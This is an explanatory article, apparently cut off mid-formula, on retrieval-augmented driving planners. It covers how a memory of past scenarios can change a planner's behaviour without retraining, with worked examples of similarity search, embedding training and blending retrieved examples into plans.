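# Retrieval-augmented AI planners: adapting to new scenarios without retraining, and what this means for safety

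## What is a planner that adapts by retrieval?

A planner chooses a sequence of actions, or a path, to reach a goal. A retrieval-augmented planner also has a searchable store of past situations outside its neural network. Before choosing an action, it looks up the stored situations most similar to the present one and takes them into account. Adding to the store can therefore change the planner's behaviour without changing the network. Much of the research concerns automated driving, where retrieval is attractive for handling rare scenarios that have few or no counterparts in the network's training data. Engineers often call these scenarios the long tail.

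A junction with failed traffic lights is a good example. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a unit of Alphabet, stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights on, Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests a confirmation check before it proceeds, a precaution from the early days of the service, and with so many signals out at once, a backlog of requests built up. The mobile network also failed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cited 63 reported cases of cars stopped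 in intersections, awaiting human commands. Waymo had about 70 dispatchers on duty at any one time for its whole fleet.

Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more context about regional outages. The company does not mention a memory of past scenarios, so the episode illustrates the problem retrieval is meant to solve but is not evidence that retrieval solves it.

### Three ways to change what the car does

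Engineers who want a car to handle dark junctions better could retrain its neural network. Retraining uses new data to change the network's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed in use. The term includes fine-tuning, which may adjust only part of the network. The engineers would gather recordings of dark junctions, train the network on them until the driving improved, and then check the new network before any car used it.

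They could also write a rule, which is quick to state but has to agree with all the others. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, point out that engineers must check each new rule against the existing ones for contradictions, and that this becomes harder as the system grows. In San Francisco, for example, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of the dark junctions, where a four-way-stop rule has to agree with whatever rule covers an officer's signals. Responding to those signals is still an unsolved problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

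The remaining option is to add a solved example to a memory. A memory is a searchable store, kept outside the weights, of past scenarios or lessons drawn from them. A scenario is a record of a situation, what the driver or planner did and, where known, how it turned out. For the dark junction, the entry might describe a four-lane crossing with no working signals and two cars already waiting, and record that the car stopped, let the other two go and then crossed.

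A little notation makes the difference plain. An ordinary learned planner computes

a = π_θ(s)

where s is the present situation, θ stands for the weights and a is the action. A planner with a memory computes

a = π_θ(s, R(s, M))

where M is the memory and R(s, M) is whatever the search returns for situation s. Retraining changes θ. Adding a solved example changes only M, and it alters the action on two conditions: the search has to return the new example when it matters, and the network has to make proper use of it. Neither follows from the fact that the example is in the store.

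### One turn of the cycle

DiLu, an early system of this kind, illustrates the whole sequence. Wen, Fu and colleagues (2023) connected an unmodified large language model to a simulated highway and gave the model a memory of driving scenarios. DiLu never encountered a failed traffic light, but its steps are easy to apply to one.

A program first turns the simulator's data into standardized sentences about the road, the car itself and the vehicles around it. A second program converts this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets the system measure how similar two scenarios are by the distance or angle between their embeddings. Each entry in the memory pairs a key, the embedding of an old scenario, with a value, the reasoning that led to the right action there, which the planner receives. The search compares the current embedding with the stored keys and returns the few closest entries,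 called the retrieved examples.

Next, the system combines general instructions, the description of the current scenario and the retrieved examples into a prompt for the language model. The model writes out its reasoning step by step and names an action, which a decoder turns into a command for the car. The system repeats these steps for each decision, and the model's weights never change. Using examples in the prompt this way is called in-context learning. DiLu depends on it heavily, because the same model could not complete the driving task without any examples.

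After a drive without a collision or other hazard, DiLu picks several key moments and adds them to its memory unchanged. After a crash, it gives the language model the scenario and the faulty reasoning, asks for the cause of the mistake and the correct decision, and stores the corrected version. Wen and colleagues note that a human expert could make these corrections, but they wanted the system to learn from its mistakes on its own. People wrote the first five entries, which are worked examples that Wen and colleagues compare to driving school.

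A planner can retrieve from its memory without adding to it while driving. In the planner that Deng and colleagues built, the car only reads from the memory, which changes through offline or periodic updates. This matters for safety because engineers can inspect an offline update before any car receives it, whereas a system that writes its own entries may act on them immediately.

Researchers test planners in two settings. An open-loop test compares planned actions with a recording that does not react to them. Suppose the human driver in the recording waited four seconds at the dark junction before crossing. A planner that proposes crossing after two seconds departs from the recording, whether or not the gap was safe. A closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, lets the planner's actions change what happens next. If the car pulls out, the other cars may or may not brake, and the planner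 must then choose its next action in the new situation.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give quite different results. A planner that copied the human driver's path exactly would get a perfect score in an open-loop test. *LiloDriver* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark made from more than 1,500 hours of real driving in four cities. On a set of hard scenarios, a replay of the human driver's recorded path scores 85.96 out of 100. This is still well above the 73.10 scored by the LiloDriver planner, the highest among the planners compared.

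### Why engineers want to avoid retraining

The first expense of retraining is data. Wen and colleagues stress how much labour and money it takes to collect and annotate driving recordings for varied situations. Rare scenarios, such as city-wide power cuts, are even harder to record because they can't be arranged on request. There may be only a handful of recordings, which is little to train on, but a planner that retrieves from memory can use even one.

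The computing needed for retraining is also expensive, and its effects are slow to appear. *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, so a new experience may need many repetitions before it influences behaviour as it should. The network also has limited capacity, so details of past experience are lost. Once training ends, the system can no longer go back to a particular past event, however relevant.

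Then there is forgetting. The same weights serve every situation, and a change that improves one can spoil another. Deng and colleagues describe the geographical version of this. Cities differ in who yields to whom, how small a gap drivers will accept and how assertively they merge, and countries differ in which side of the road they use. No one of these habits is a refinement of another. If engineers adjust the weights to suit one region, the planner may get worse elsewhere. The remedy in their paper is to keep one set of weights for general driving skill and to look up local habits by location. They state the aim as a condition on every region *l*:

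V⁽ˡ⁾(π(·|·, l)) ≥ V⁽ˡ⁾(π_b)

Here V⁽ˡ⁾ is the expected reward from driving in region *l*, the left side is for the planner with access to the regional memory, and π_b is a baseline without it. The planner with the memory should do at least as well as the baseline in every region. This is a design target, and only testing can show whether a given planner meets it.

For safety, perhaps the biggest drawback of retraining is that the network has to be validated again. Yao and colleagues warn that retraining for rare cases risks destabilizing "previously validated behaviors". If an engineer has shown that a network stops for pedestrians, that evidence applies only to the weights that were tested, and retraining changes them. Deng and colleagues cite the extensive retraining and validation that Waymo undertakes before it enters a new metropolitan area.

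All four complaints come from researchers who were proposing an alternative to retraining, and they are arguments that don't quantify the drawbacks. The recalls that Rivers reported give some idea of how much a rare situation can disrupt an operator's service. One of the two concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, none of which led to a collision or an injury. As a temporary remedy, it took its whole fleet off freeways. A fault that appears at a few construction sites can thus lead an operator to withdraw an ability everywhere until it has built and checked a fix.

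Adding an example to a planner's memory should be a smaller intervention than retraining, because it should change behaviour only in scenarios similar to that example. Each addition still changes behaviour, so the planner needs some new checks afterwards. Experiments are needed to determine whether planners with a memory can do without retraining.

### Where the idea comes from

Planning from stored cases is older than the neural networks that now use it. In the 1980s Kristian Hammond built CHEF, a program that devised Szechwan-style recipes. CHEF stored its successful plans, indexed by the goals they satisfied and the problems they avoided. When it received a new order, it retrieved the best match and altered it. A summary of Hammond's work on the site CogSci Summaries gives the example of an order for beef with broccoli. The two old recipes to choose from are tofu with broccoli and beef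 with green beans. Each shares one ingredient with the order, so counting shared features would not decide between them. The beef dish is the better start because the meat usually determines the seasoning in a stir-fry, and swapping one vegetable for another is easier than replacing tofu with beef and changing the seasoning.

CHEF also learned from failure. When a recipe went wrong, the program worked out why, used that explanation to find a repair strategy in memory, and saved the repaired plan. It also stored the failure under the features that had predicted it, so that it could anticipate similar failures. Three decades later, DiLu handles crashes in nearly the same way, with a language model supplying the explanation.

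Case-based planning, the field that grew out of this work, assumed that adapting an old plan should take less work than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995) tested this mathematically in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*. They compared how the computing effort for each task grows on the hardest problems, and found no provable gain in efficiency from reuse. If the planner must also be "conservative", keeping as much of the old plan as it can, reuse can be strictly harder than planning from scratch, because the new plan has to stay close to the old one as well as work.

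Nebel and Koehler's result means we can't assume in general that having old plans makes a planner faster. But the result concerns worst cases, and ordinary problems may be easier. It also concerns computing effort, while today's driving planners use memory mainly to supply knowledge missing from their weights. A solved example of a dark junction could be useful even if it saved no computing.

Retrieval came to neural networks largely through text. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages retrieved from a document collection. Two years later Goyal and colleagues brought retrieval into reinforcement learning and explicitly linked it to the older tradition of reasoning from cases. They trained one network to search recorded runs, including runs of Atari video games, and pass what it found to a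 second network that chose the actions. The first network compared the present moment with what had led up to each recorded moment and returned a summary of what had followed. The agents learned faster with retrieval than without it, and scored higher on the Atari games. They still learned by changing their weights, however, so the experiment showed that looking up past episodes is useful but not whether it can replace training. DiLu went further toward replacing training, since its language model received no driving training and relied on the examples in its input.

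### Scenarios are not documents

Retrieval-augmented generation usually searches documents, and a driving system could do the same, most obviously with traffic law. For a junction with inoperative signals, a search of Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) would return an instruction to stop and then proceed with caution when it is safe. If two vehicles arrive from different roads at the same time, the one on the left generally yields. The Hong Kong Transport Department is less strict, asking drivers to slow down, or stop as necessary, and to treat the place as a junction without signals. Under Rule 176 of *The Official Highway Code*, British drivers should treat it as an unmarked junction and take great care.

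Each text states what a driver must do but leaves the driver to judge when it is safe. A statute cannot show, for example, how long a gap in heavy traffic needs to be. A memory of scenarios adds records of what somebody did at a particular junction and what happened as a result. It might include a driver who waited too long and blocked an ambulance. Such a record has no legal authority, and the action in it may have been lucky or plainly wrong.

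The San Francisco outage shows why the difference matters. Waymo's cars already had the equivalent of the Californian rule and applied it thousands of times. The problem was that a precaution that had worked in smaller outages broke down when signals failed across the city. A store of traffic law would have returned the same paragraph at every junction. A record of an earlier large outage could in principle have supplied the missing lesson, if someone had stored one and the search had matched it to the new situation.

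The boundary is not perfectly sharp. The memory that Deng and colleagues use holds a compact numerical summary of how traffic has behaved at each location, rather than laws or individual episodes. The car retrieves the summary using its own position on the map. This lookup is simple because the car knows where it is, whereas a planner that draws on individual scenarios must first work out which of its stored situations the present one resembles.

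## How does it find a past scenario that resembles the present one?

A planner searches its memory by comparing embeddings. The results depend on which facts about a scenario its designers chose to include in the embedding, and on which scenarios they trained a network to place close together or far apart. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from automated driving, and much of it from open-loop tests.

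### What goes into the embedding

DiLu turns a scenario into sentences and embeds the text. Other planners start from the car's sensors. *RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines eight frames of video with 28 readings of the car's recent motion, such as speed and acceleration, and uses a small trained network to condense them into 1,024 numbers. *RealDrive* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) embeds the positions of the car and surrounding road users over the past two seconds, along with the centrelines of nearby lanes, but no images. *RAC3* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains one embedding for both images and text, so a picture of an unusual hazard can retrieve an old case together with its written description.

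A difference that the embedding leaves out can't affect the search. Ding and colleagues mention that map data can include traffic lights, but their experiments used only lane centrelines. In their embedding, a junction with failed lights would differ from one with working lights only in how the traffic moved. Video shows the lights, but it also shows details that rarely affect whether to stop, such as the weather, the buildings and the colour of the cars.

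Some planners look up memories by location rather than similarity, as Deng and colleagues did for regional driving habits. The planner in *Driving on Memory* (2026) retrieves memories stored near the car's current position. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it would return earlier visits to the same junction. These are a good guide to the lanes, but they could mislead the planner about who goes first if the lights were working during those visits.

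### Measuring how alike two scenarios are

Many systems use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lists' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of that list's squared numbers. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The usual alternative is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, where a smaller distance means a closer match.

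Real embeddings have dozens or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an embedding based on how scenes look gives a dark city junction the numbers (4, 3). The memory holds two records. The first, at (3, 4), shows the same junction on an ordinary day, when the light was green and the driver went straight through. The second, at (5, 0), shows a country crossroads with stop signs, in the rain. The driver there stopped, let two waiting cars go and then crossed, which is also the right thing to do at the dark junction.

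All three embeddings have length 5. The green-light record scores (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96, and the crossroads scores (4×5 + 3×0) / (5×5) = 0.80. The search therefore ranks the green-light record first, although what its driver did would be wrong at a dark junction. It scores higher because the buildings, lanes and kerbs all match and the signal fills only a few pixels.

Euclidean distance gives the same ranking, with 1.41 for the green light and 3.16 for the crossroads. The two measures always give the same ranking when every embedding has the same length, but can differ otherwise. For example, an embedding of (8, 6) has a cosine similarity of 1 with (4, 3), the maximum, but lies 5 units away from it.

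The simplest nearest-neighbour search checks every key in the memory. *Driving-RAG* (Chang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes several shortcuts for large memories. One groups the keys into clusters and searches only the cluster nearest to the present scenario. Another, called hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW), links each key to some of its neighbours and arranges the links in layers. The search starts in a sparse top layer, moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the present scenario, then continues in the denser layers below.

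These shortcuts save time but can miss the closest match. Chang and colleagues found that an HNSW search with few links per key could stop too early among the many near-identical records of ordinary driving. This is a problem for rare scenarios, which tend to lie at the edge of the collection. To fix this, they kept the unusual records and only a small sample of the common ones, which made the search faster with little loss of accuracy.

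A nearest-neighbour search returns a record even when nothing in the memory is suitable, so Chang and colleagues set a maximum distance. If the closest record lies beyond it, their system treats the stored records as unsuitable and adds the new scenario to the memory.

### Training the embedding on what drivers did

In the example, the trouble lies in the embedding rather than in the formula. Designers can train the embedding network so that scenarios calling for the same action move closer together, and a common way to do this is the triplet loss:

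max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0)

Each training step uses three recorded scenarios: an anchor, *a*; a positive, *p*, which should be close to the anchor; and a negative, *n*, which should be farther away. The distance between two embeddings is *d*. The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. It falls to zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin.

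Suppose the training data include an earlier dark junction, also at (4, 3), with the crossroads as the positive example and the green light as the negative example. With a margin of 1, the loss is 3.16 − 1.41 + 1 = 2.75, so training adjusts the network. The table shows one arrangement that would reduce the loss to zero, with the dark junction still at (4, 3).

| Stored scenario | Embedding by looks | Cosine similarity | Embedding after training | Cosine similarity |
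|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same junction, green light | (3, 4) | 0.96 | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| Country crossroads, stop signs | (5, 0) | 0.80 | (3, 4) | 0.96 |

The distances are now 1.41 to the crossroads and 4.47 to the green light, and the loss is zero. The choice of negatives matters a great deal. An empty motorway would already be far from the dark junction, so using it as the negative would produce no loss and the network would learn nothing. The green light at the same junction is a hard negative, meaning that the untrained embedding wrongly places it close to the dark junction. Wang and colleagues look for hard negatives when they train their embedding of images and text.

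RAG-Driver was an early test of this kind of training. Yuan and colleagues used a collection of American driving videos in which people had described each action and the reason for it, such as stopping because the traffic ahead had stopped. They chose positive and negative examples by comparing the wording of these descriptions, giving more weight to rarer words. Training placed scenarios with similarly worded descriptions close together. The search returned the two closest records by cosine similarity, and a language model used them to describe the driving, justify it and predict the car's next speed and turning angle.

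Replacing a video-only retriever with this one raised the score for justifications from 83.1 to 109.1 on CIDEr, a measure that rewards distinctive wording shared with human-written sentences. It also reduced steering error from 5.61 to 4.48 degrees.

The improvement in steering is the more convincing of the two. The retriever had learned to find records with similar wording, which CIDEr rewards, so we would expect a higher score even if the examples were no better as guides to driving. Steering error doesn't depend on wording. It was also 5.61 degrees when the model received no examples, so examples chosen by visual similarity had not improved steering. But the model predicted speed slightly better without examples, with an error of 0.67 metres per second, against 0.69 with the trained retriever and 0.78 when retrieval used video alone.

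The better retriever also differed in both its special training and its use of motion readings, so some of its advantage may come from having the car's speed and acceleration in the embedding.

RealDrive, by Ding and colleagues, offers a cleaner comparison between its own embedding, taken from a network trained to plan a path, and a general one trained to represent the whole scenario. On recordings from Waymo, the average collision rate was 0.0026 with the planning embedding, 0.0035 with the general one, and 0.0043 for a planner without retrieval. The general embedding therefore reduced collisions by about half as much as the planning embedding did. It also slightly increased the planner's position error compared with no retrieval, while the planning embedding reduced it. These are open-loop results, so the collisions are between planned paths and recorded road users.

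A more recent system, *TraVEL* (2026), applies the idea to video search. Its network learns from the path that the recording car took, so it places clips with the same motion close together even when the surroundings differ. In one example, the similarity of two clips that look alike but show incompatible motion falls to 0.094, while that of a pair with matching paths rises to 0.462.

Such training has a limit. The network can learn from what the driver went on to do, but during a search the car's next move is still undecided, so the embedding has to reflect a guess based on the scene so far. If the network has never learned that an unlit signal means stopping, it may embed a junction with unlit signals close to junctions with green lights, and the search will then return examples that support the mistake. To measure how much perfect foresight could improve the search, Ding and colleagues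 gave it the human driver's actual future path. The planner's position error fell from 0.152 to 0.069 and its average collision rate from 0.0026 to 0.0021.

This also limits how far a planner can adapt without retraining, because the embedding network has its own weights, which determine when the search will find a new record. Yuan and colleagues trained their retriever further on data from London, where the roads and traffic differ from those in the American videos, and the scores for describing London driving improved a little. Training the retriever took half an hour on one processor, compared with six hours on eight processors for the language model. But a retrained embedding network gives every scenario new numbers, so the engineers must recompute all the stored keys and check again which records the search returns.

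### Comparing the arrangement of the traffic

A system can also keep scenery out of the comparison by removing it before making the embedding. Driving-RAG represents each moment as a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. The points stand for vehicles and parts of the road, and the links record relations such as one vehicle being ahead of another or to its left. A scenario is a sequence of these graphs.

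To compare two scenarios, Chang and colleagues use a distance called Graph-DTW. It has two ingredients. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match up the contents of one graph with those of another. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses time, so that a slow merge can line up with a fast one. The direct calculation takes more than 960 milliseconds, which is too slow for a moving car, so they train a network to produce embeddings whose distances approximate Graph-DTW. For each pair of scenarios in training, the penalty is

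(d(x, y) − D(x, y))²

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and D is the Graph-DTW distance. The triplet loss only settles which of two scenarios should be closer, whereas this penalty gives every pair a target distance. The network must also be able to reconstruct the links in each graph from its embedding, which discourages it from discarding the basic layout.

Chang and colleagues then tested a language model as a planner on recordings of busy junctions and motorway merges, giving it similar examples, random examples or none. On the motorway, the planned path was on average 4.94 metres from the human driver's without examples, 2.28 metres with random examples and 1.83 metres with similar ones. Most of the improvement came from providing any examples of human driving, similar or not. Similarity mattered more for collisions, which fell from 4.9% without examples to 4.0% with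 random examples and 1.9% with similar ones. The test used only hundreds of scenarios, so these percentages are based on a small number of collisions.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriver-RAG*, used the same distance in a camera-based planner. They argue that scenes with identical backgrounds but different traffic-light phases are hard to distinguish using pixel embeddings, which is the problem in the worked example. Their system first detects the vehicles, lanes, signs and signals in the camera images, then builds a graph from them and searches for records with similar graphs.

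Zhao and colleagues tested it in closed loop on 220 short simulated routes. The driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, was 85.14 without retrieval, 86.65 with retrieval by visual similarity and 89.12 with retrieval by graph. This is stronger evidence than the open-loop comparisons. Nearly all of the benefit came from using graphs, because the score was still 88.92 when they trained the embedding only to reconstruct the graphs, without matching the Graph-DTW distances.

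The graph can only be as accurate as the detector's output. If a junction's traffic lights are out and the detector has a category for unlit signals, the graph can distinguish this junction from a working one. If the detector misses the signals altogether, the graph shows a junction without lights, which is still a fairly good description. If it mistakes a reflection for a green light, the search will retrieve scenarios with green lights.

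### Retrieving the case that is easiest to adapt

All of these methods treat the most similar record, under the right measure, as the most useful one. Researchers in case-based reasoning, the field that produced CHEF, questioned this in the 1990s. In *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, Smyth and Keane proposed retrieving the case that would be easiest to adapt.

The Déjà Vu system wrote control programs for vehicles that carry coils of steel along tracks in a mill. For example, it might need a program that moves a loaded vehicle at two speeds when its memory holds one that moves an empty vehicle at a single speed. Déjà Vu has a set of routines that each make one kind of change, such as adding a second speed. During the search, it checks which routines an old program would need and discards the program if any difference has no routine to handle it. It also looks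 for side effects. A faster vehicle uses more power and may run out, and a vehicle carrying a coil of a different diameter must hold it at a different height or risk hitting an overhead obstacle. The search returns the program that it estimates will take the least work to change and repair.

Smyth and Keane compared this with ordinary similarity search on 45 problems. Similarity search found the most adaptable case 70% of the time with 45 stored cases from a single plant, but only 12% of the time with 120 cases from eight plants. It favoured cases from the same plant as the new problem because their track and vehicle names matched exactly, even though a program from another plant was often easier to adapt. The green light at the same junction is the same kind of mistake.

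Adaptation-guided retrieval found the most adaptable case every time in both trials, but the search used the system's own knowledge of how to adapt cases, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Its speed is better evidence of its value. Déjà Vu solved all 45 problems in 120 seconds with adaptation-guided retrieval, compared with 280 seconds when it retrieved by similarity and adapted the result.

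Adapting the country crossroads record to the dark junction would mean changing the number of lanes and the positions of the waiting cars, while adapting the green-light record would mean changing the decision about whether to stop. The crossroads is therefore the better starting point, even though it looks different. This comparison is harder for a neural network, which lacks the explicit list of possible changes that Déjà Vu had.

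Recent work on language-model agents in software estimates usefulness from experience instead. According to the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025), similarity search is still the dominant method for these agents. *MemRL* (2026) adds a second step. It first selects memories whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and then ranks them by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

where usefulness is an estimate learned from how well things went when the agent used the memory before, and λ sets how much this counts. Take the original similarities of 0.96 for the green light and 0.80 for the crossroads, and suppose that their usefulness at dark junctions is 0.2 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the crossroads wins by 0.85 to 0.58.

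This works only if the crossroads passes the first step, and a similarity threshold of 0.9 would exclude it before the ranking. Rare scenarios are also a problem, because the planner has almost no history from which to estimate the usefulness of a record it has hardly ever used.

*Jetriever* (2026) removes the first step and scores every stored memory by whether it would help answer the question. In its example, the memory needed to answer a question is relevant only because macarons contain almond flour, a link that a search by wording misses. *UpliftMem* (2026) scores whole sets of memories by how much they improve the agent's performance, because a memory's value can depend on the others in the set. None of these three methods was developed for driving, where testing whether a memory helps could cause a crash.

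### What a similarity score cannot show

Suppose the memory gains two records of other dark junctions, both with a similarity of 0.96 to the present one. In the first, the only notable difference is a delivery van parked at the kerb. In the second, a police officer is waving the traffic through, and the driver crosses without stopping. The first record is a sound guide, but the second would be dangerous to copy at a junction with no officer. Their scores are equal because the formula combines every agreement and difference into a single number.

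Training can make the embedding more sensitive to police officers, but the importance of a detail depends on the rest of the scene. The van matters only if it hides someone about to step into the road. Chang and colleagues partly address this by comparing the retrieved records with the present scenario and removing any whose relations between vehicles and lanes do not match. In all four comparisons with and without this check, the check made the planner confused about its destination less often, but it reduced collisions in only one. The check covers only the relations that the designers thought to record. When the planner decides how to use a retrieved example, it has to judge whether any other difference changes the right action.

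## How does a retrieved scenario change the plan?

The planner can rarely copy the path from a retrieved record, because the other cars are in different places and the road has a different shape. Researchers have tried at least five ways of using a retrieved example: as text for a language model to read, as evidence about the next step, as an input for computing the path, as a guide for choosing a simpler driver's settings, and as data for a few moments of training. These designs differ in how much of the example reaches the plan and how freely the planner can depart from it. Most come from work on automated driving, in simulation or on recordings, and one comes from work on instructional videos.

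### Examples in the prompt

DiLu puts the retrieved examples in the language model's prompt, each with the reasoning that led to the right action. Wen and colleagues have the model reason step by step before it chooses an action, because they expect it to hallucinate more if it decides immediately.

The country crossroads record retrieved at the dark junction might contain the reasoning that a car on the left arrived first, so it should cross first. Suppose a cyclist is now waiting where the record has a car. No other part of DiLu adapts the old reasoning, so the language model has to apply the same principle to the cyclist. It could also ignore the example, or follow it where it doesn't apply. The one firm limit is the final decoder, which accepts only actions from a short list, such as changing lane or slowing down.

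Storing the reasoning with the action is more useful than storing the action alone, because the model can then check whether the reason still holds. If a record contained only the instruction to wait, the model would have no way to tell when waiting was no longer necessary.

*PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) uses examples in the prompt to control driving style. Fifteen people drove routes in a simulator, repeating each route under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. Conservative driving meant keeping their speed low and yielding whenever possible, while aggressive driving meant tailgating, cutting off merging vehicles and driving as fast as they could without crashing. The recordings went into three memories, one for each style.

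At every step, PersonaDrive retrieves two examples from the memory for the chosen style. Each contains an image from the front camera, the car's recent speed and throttle, the navigation command, the next two target points on the route, a written comment on the driving, and the ten positions the car occupied over the following 2.5 seconds. The prompt contains these examples, followed by the current image, speed, command and target points, and a question about what the car should do next. The model writes its own comment and predicts two sets of points, one spaced about a metre apart, which determines the steering, and one spaced a quarter of a second apart, which determines the speed.

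PersonaDrive starts from a model that could already drive from a single image. According to Srewa and colleagues, such a model treats examples like any other input, and they barely change what it does. They therefore fine-tuned it on prompts containing two retrieved examples, with the path the driver took as the correct answer. In the human recordings, the examples and the answer always came from the same driving style, but the style was not labeled, so the model could improve its predictions by inferring it from the examples. The resulting skill seems to depend on the prompt's format. With one example instead of two, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the original model did with none.

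After this training the weights stay fixed, and switching to another memory changes the driving. In closed-loop tests, the planner averaged 5.05 metres per second with the conservative memory and 6.05 with the aggressive one, an increase of 20%. Only the memory differed between the runs, so this is unusually direct evidence that stored examples can change a plan. The human drivers' average speed was 79% higher under the aggressive instruction than under the conservative one. They drove different routes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the examples move the planner only part of the way towards the behaviour they record.

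### Mixing two sets of probabilities

In *RAP*, Zare, Niu and colleagues (2024) built a planner for instructional videos. It takes pictures of the starting point and the goal, and lists the steps between them. For example, if the first picture shows butter being added to a pan and the second shows a flipped slice of French toast, it should list melting the butter, putting the bread in the pan and flipping the bread.

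A neural network assigns a probability to every possible next step. Separately, the planner searches a memory of 1,000 entries, each of which pairs a context with the step that followed it. A function called softmax converts the similarities of the nearest entries into probabilities that add up to 1, with the closest entries counting most. The planner then combines the two predictions:

P(step) = λ P_memory(step) + (1 − λ) P_network(step)

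Zare and colleagues set λ, the weight given to the memory, to 0.1. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.48 to putting the bread in the pan and 0.42 to melting the butter, while the memory gives 0.1 and 0.9. The combined probabilities are 0.442 for the bread and 0.468 for the butter, so the memory changes the plan. If the network's probabilities had been further apart, at 0.60 for the bread and 0.30 for the butter, the combined probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.36, and the bread would still come first.

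Under this rule, the combined probability differs from the network's own by λ times the difference between the memory's prediction and the network's. With λ = 0.1, retrieval can therefore shift the probability of a step by at most 0.1. It can change the network's first choice only when the network gives that choice a probability less than 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, above that of its second choice.

But the limit applies only to a single step. Each prediction depends on the steps already chosen, so one changed step can alter the rest of the plan. The weight of 0.1 also stays the same however poor the match. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 even when every entry in the memory is unlike the present case, and the planner cannot disregard them all.

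This memory is also harder to extend than DiLu's. Its keys are lists of numbers that Zare and colleagues trained along with the network, rather than records of particular videos, so an engineer can't teach the planner a new case just by saving it. Retrieval improved the results modestly. On one collection of videos, the share of plans that exactly matched the recorded sequence rose from 18.5% to 20.3%.

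### Blending inside a diffusion planner

A diffusion planner uses a network trained to recover recorded driving actions after random noise has been added to them. To make a plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps, guided by the lanes and the movements of other road users. In RealDrive, this produces a sequence of accelerations and steering movements, which a simple mathematical model of a car turns into a path covering the next four seconds.

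Ding and colleagues bring the retrieved scenario into every step of this process. They add noise to the retrieved actions to match the current stage, then blend them with the planner's own unfinished actions:

blend = λ × retrieved + (1 − λ) × present

The same rule applies to the observations, so the network draws on the traffic and lanes in both the old scenario and the present one. Because the blending happens in the network's internal representation, the two scenarios don't need the same number of cars or lanes.

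The weight λ changes as the noise disappears:

λ(h) = hⁿ / (hⁿ + (1 − h)ᵐ)

Here h measures how much of the process remains, and falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. n and m control the shape of the curve. If both are 2, the weight at h = 0.75 is 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9. The table compares this curve with the one Ding and colleagues used in their main experiments, where n is 2 and m is 1.

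| h | λ when n = 2, m = 2 | λ when n = 2, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With n = 2 and m = 1, the retrieved scenario has more than half the weight during the first four of their planner's ten steps, and the present scenario has more during the last six. They tried several weighting curves, and those that were flattest near the end of the process gave the lowest position errors. They attribute this to the network needing time to adjust what it has taken from the example. Steep curves did worse, probably because they changed the blend too abruptly between steps.

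At the start, when λ is 1, noise hides almost all of the retrieved path. By the time the path is clear, its weight has fallen close to zero, so we might expect the retrieved path to influence the general course of a plan more than its details. At the dark junction, the crossroads record could contribute the pattern of slowing, stopping and setting off again, while the current traffic determines where the car stops and how long it waits.

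Earlier planners of this type blended only the actions. Ding and colleagues argue that such a planner copies old behaviour without accounting for how the two scenarios differ. In their open-loop tests on Waymo recordings, the average collision rate was 0.0026 when they blended both actions and observations, 0.0034 with actions alone and 0.0033 with observations alone. As with PersonaDrive, the network had to learn how to use examples. When they added retrieval to a network trained without it, its position error was slightly higher than with no retrieval.

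### Choosing settings for a rule-based driver

In LiloDriver, the retrieved scenarios affect the path only indirectly, by changing the settings of a rule-based driver that controls the car ten times a second. These settings include the smallest gap it leaves to the vehicle in front and how hard it accelerates or brakes.

Yao and colleagues first group the stored scenarios with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. It finds a scenario with at least a minimum number of neighbours within a given distance, forms a cluster around it, and extends the cluster through any neighbours that also meet this minimum. For each cluster, the system then tries many combinations of settings in simulation and keeps the one that scores best. The planner therefore retrieves tested settings from the memory rather than the actions of a particular driver.

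On the road, a language model reads a description of the current scenario and examples from the memory, then chooses a way of driving. It does this only once every 15 seconds because it is too slow to control the car directly. The rule-based driver keeps reacting to traffic in between.

A formula known as the intelligent driver model shows what a setting can do. When the car and the vehicle ahead are travelling at the same speed, the formula is

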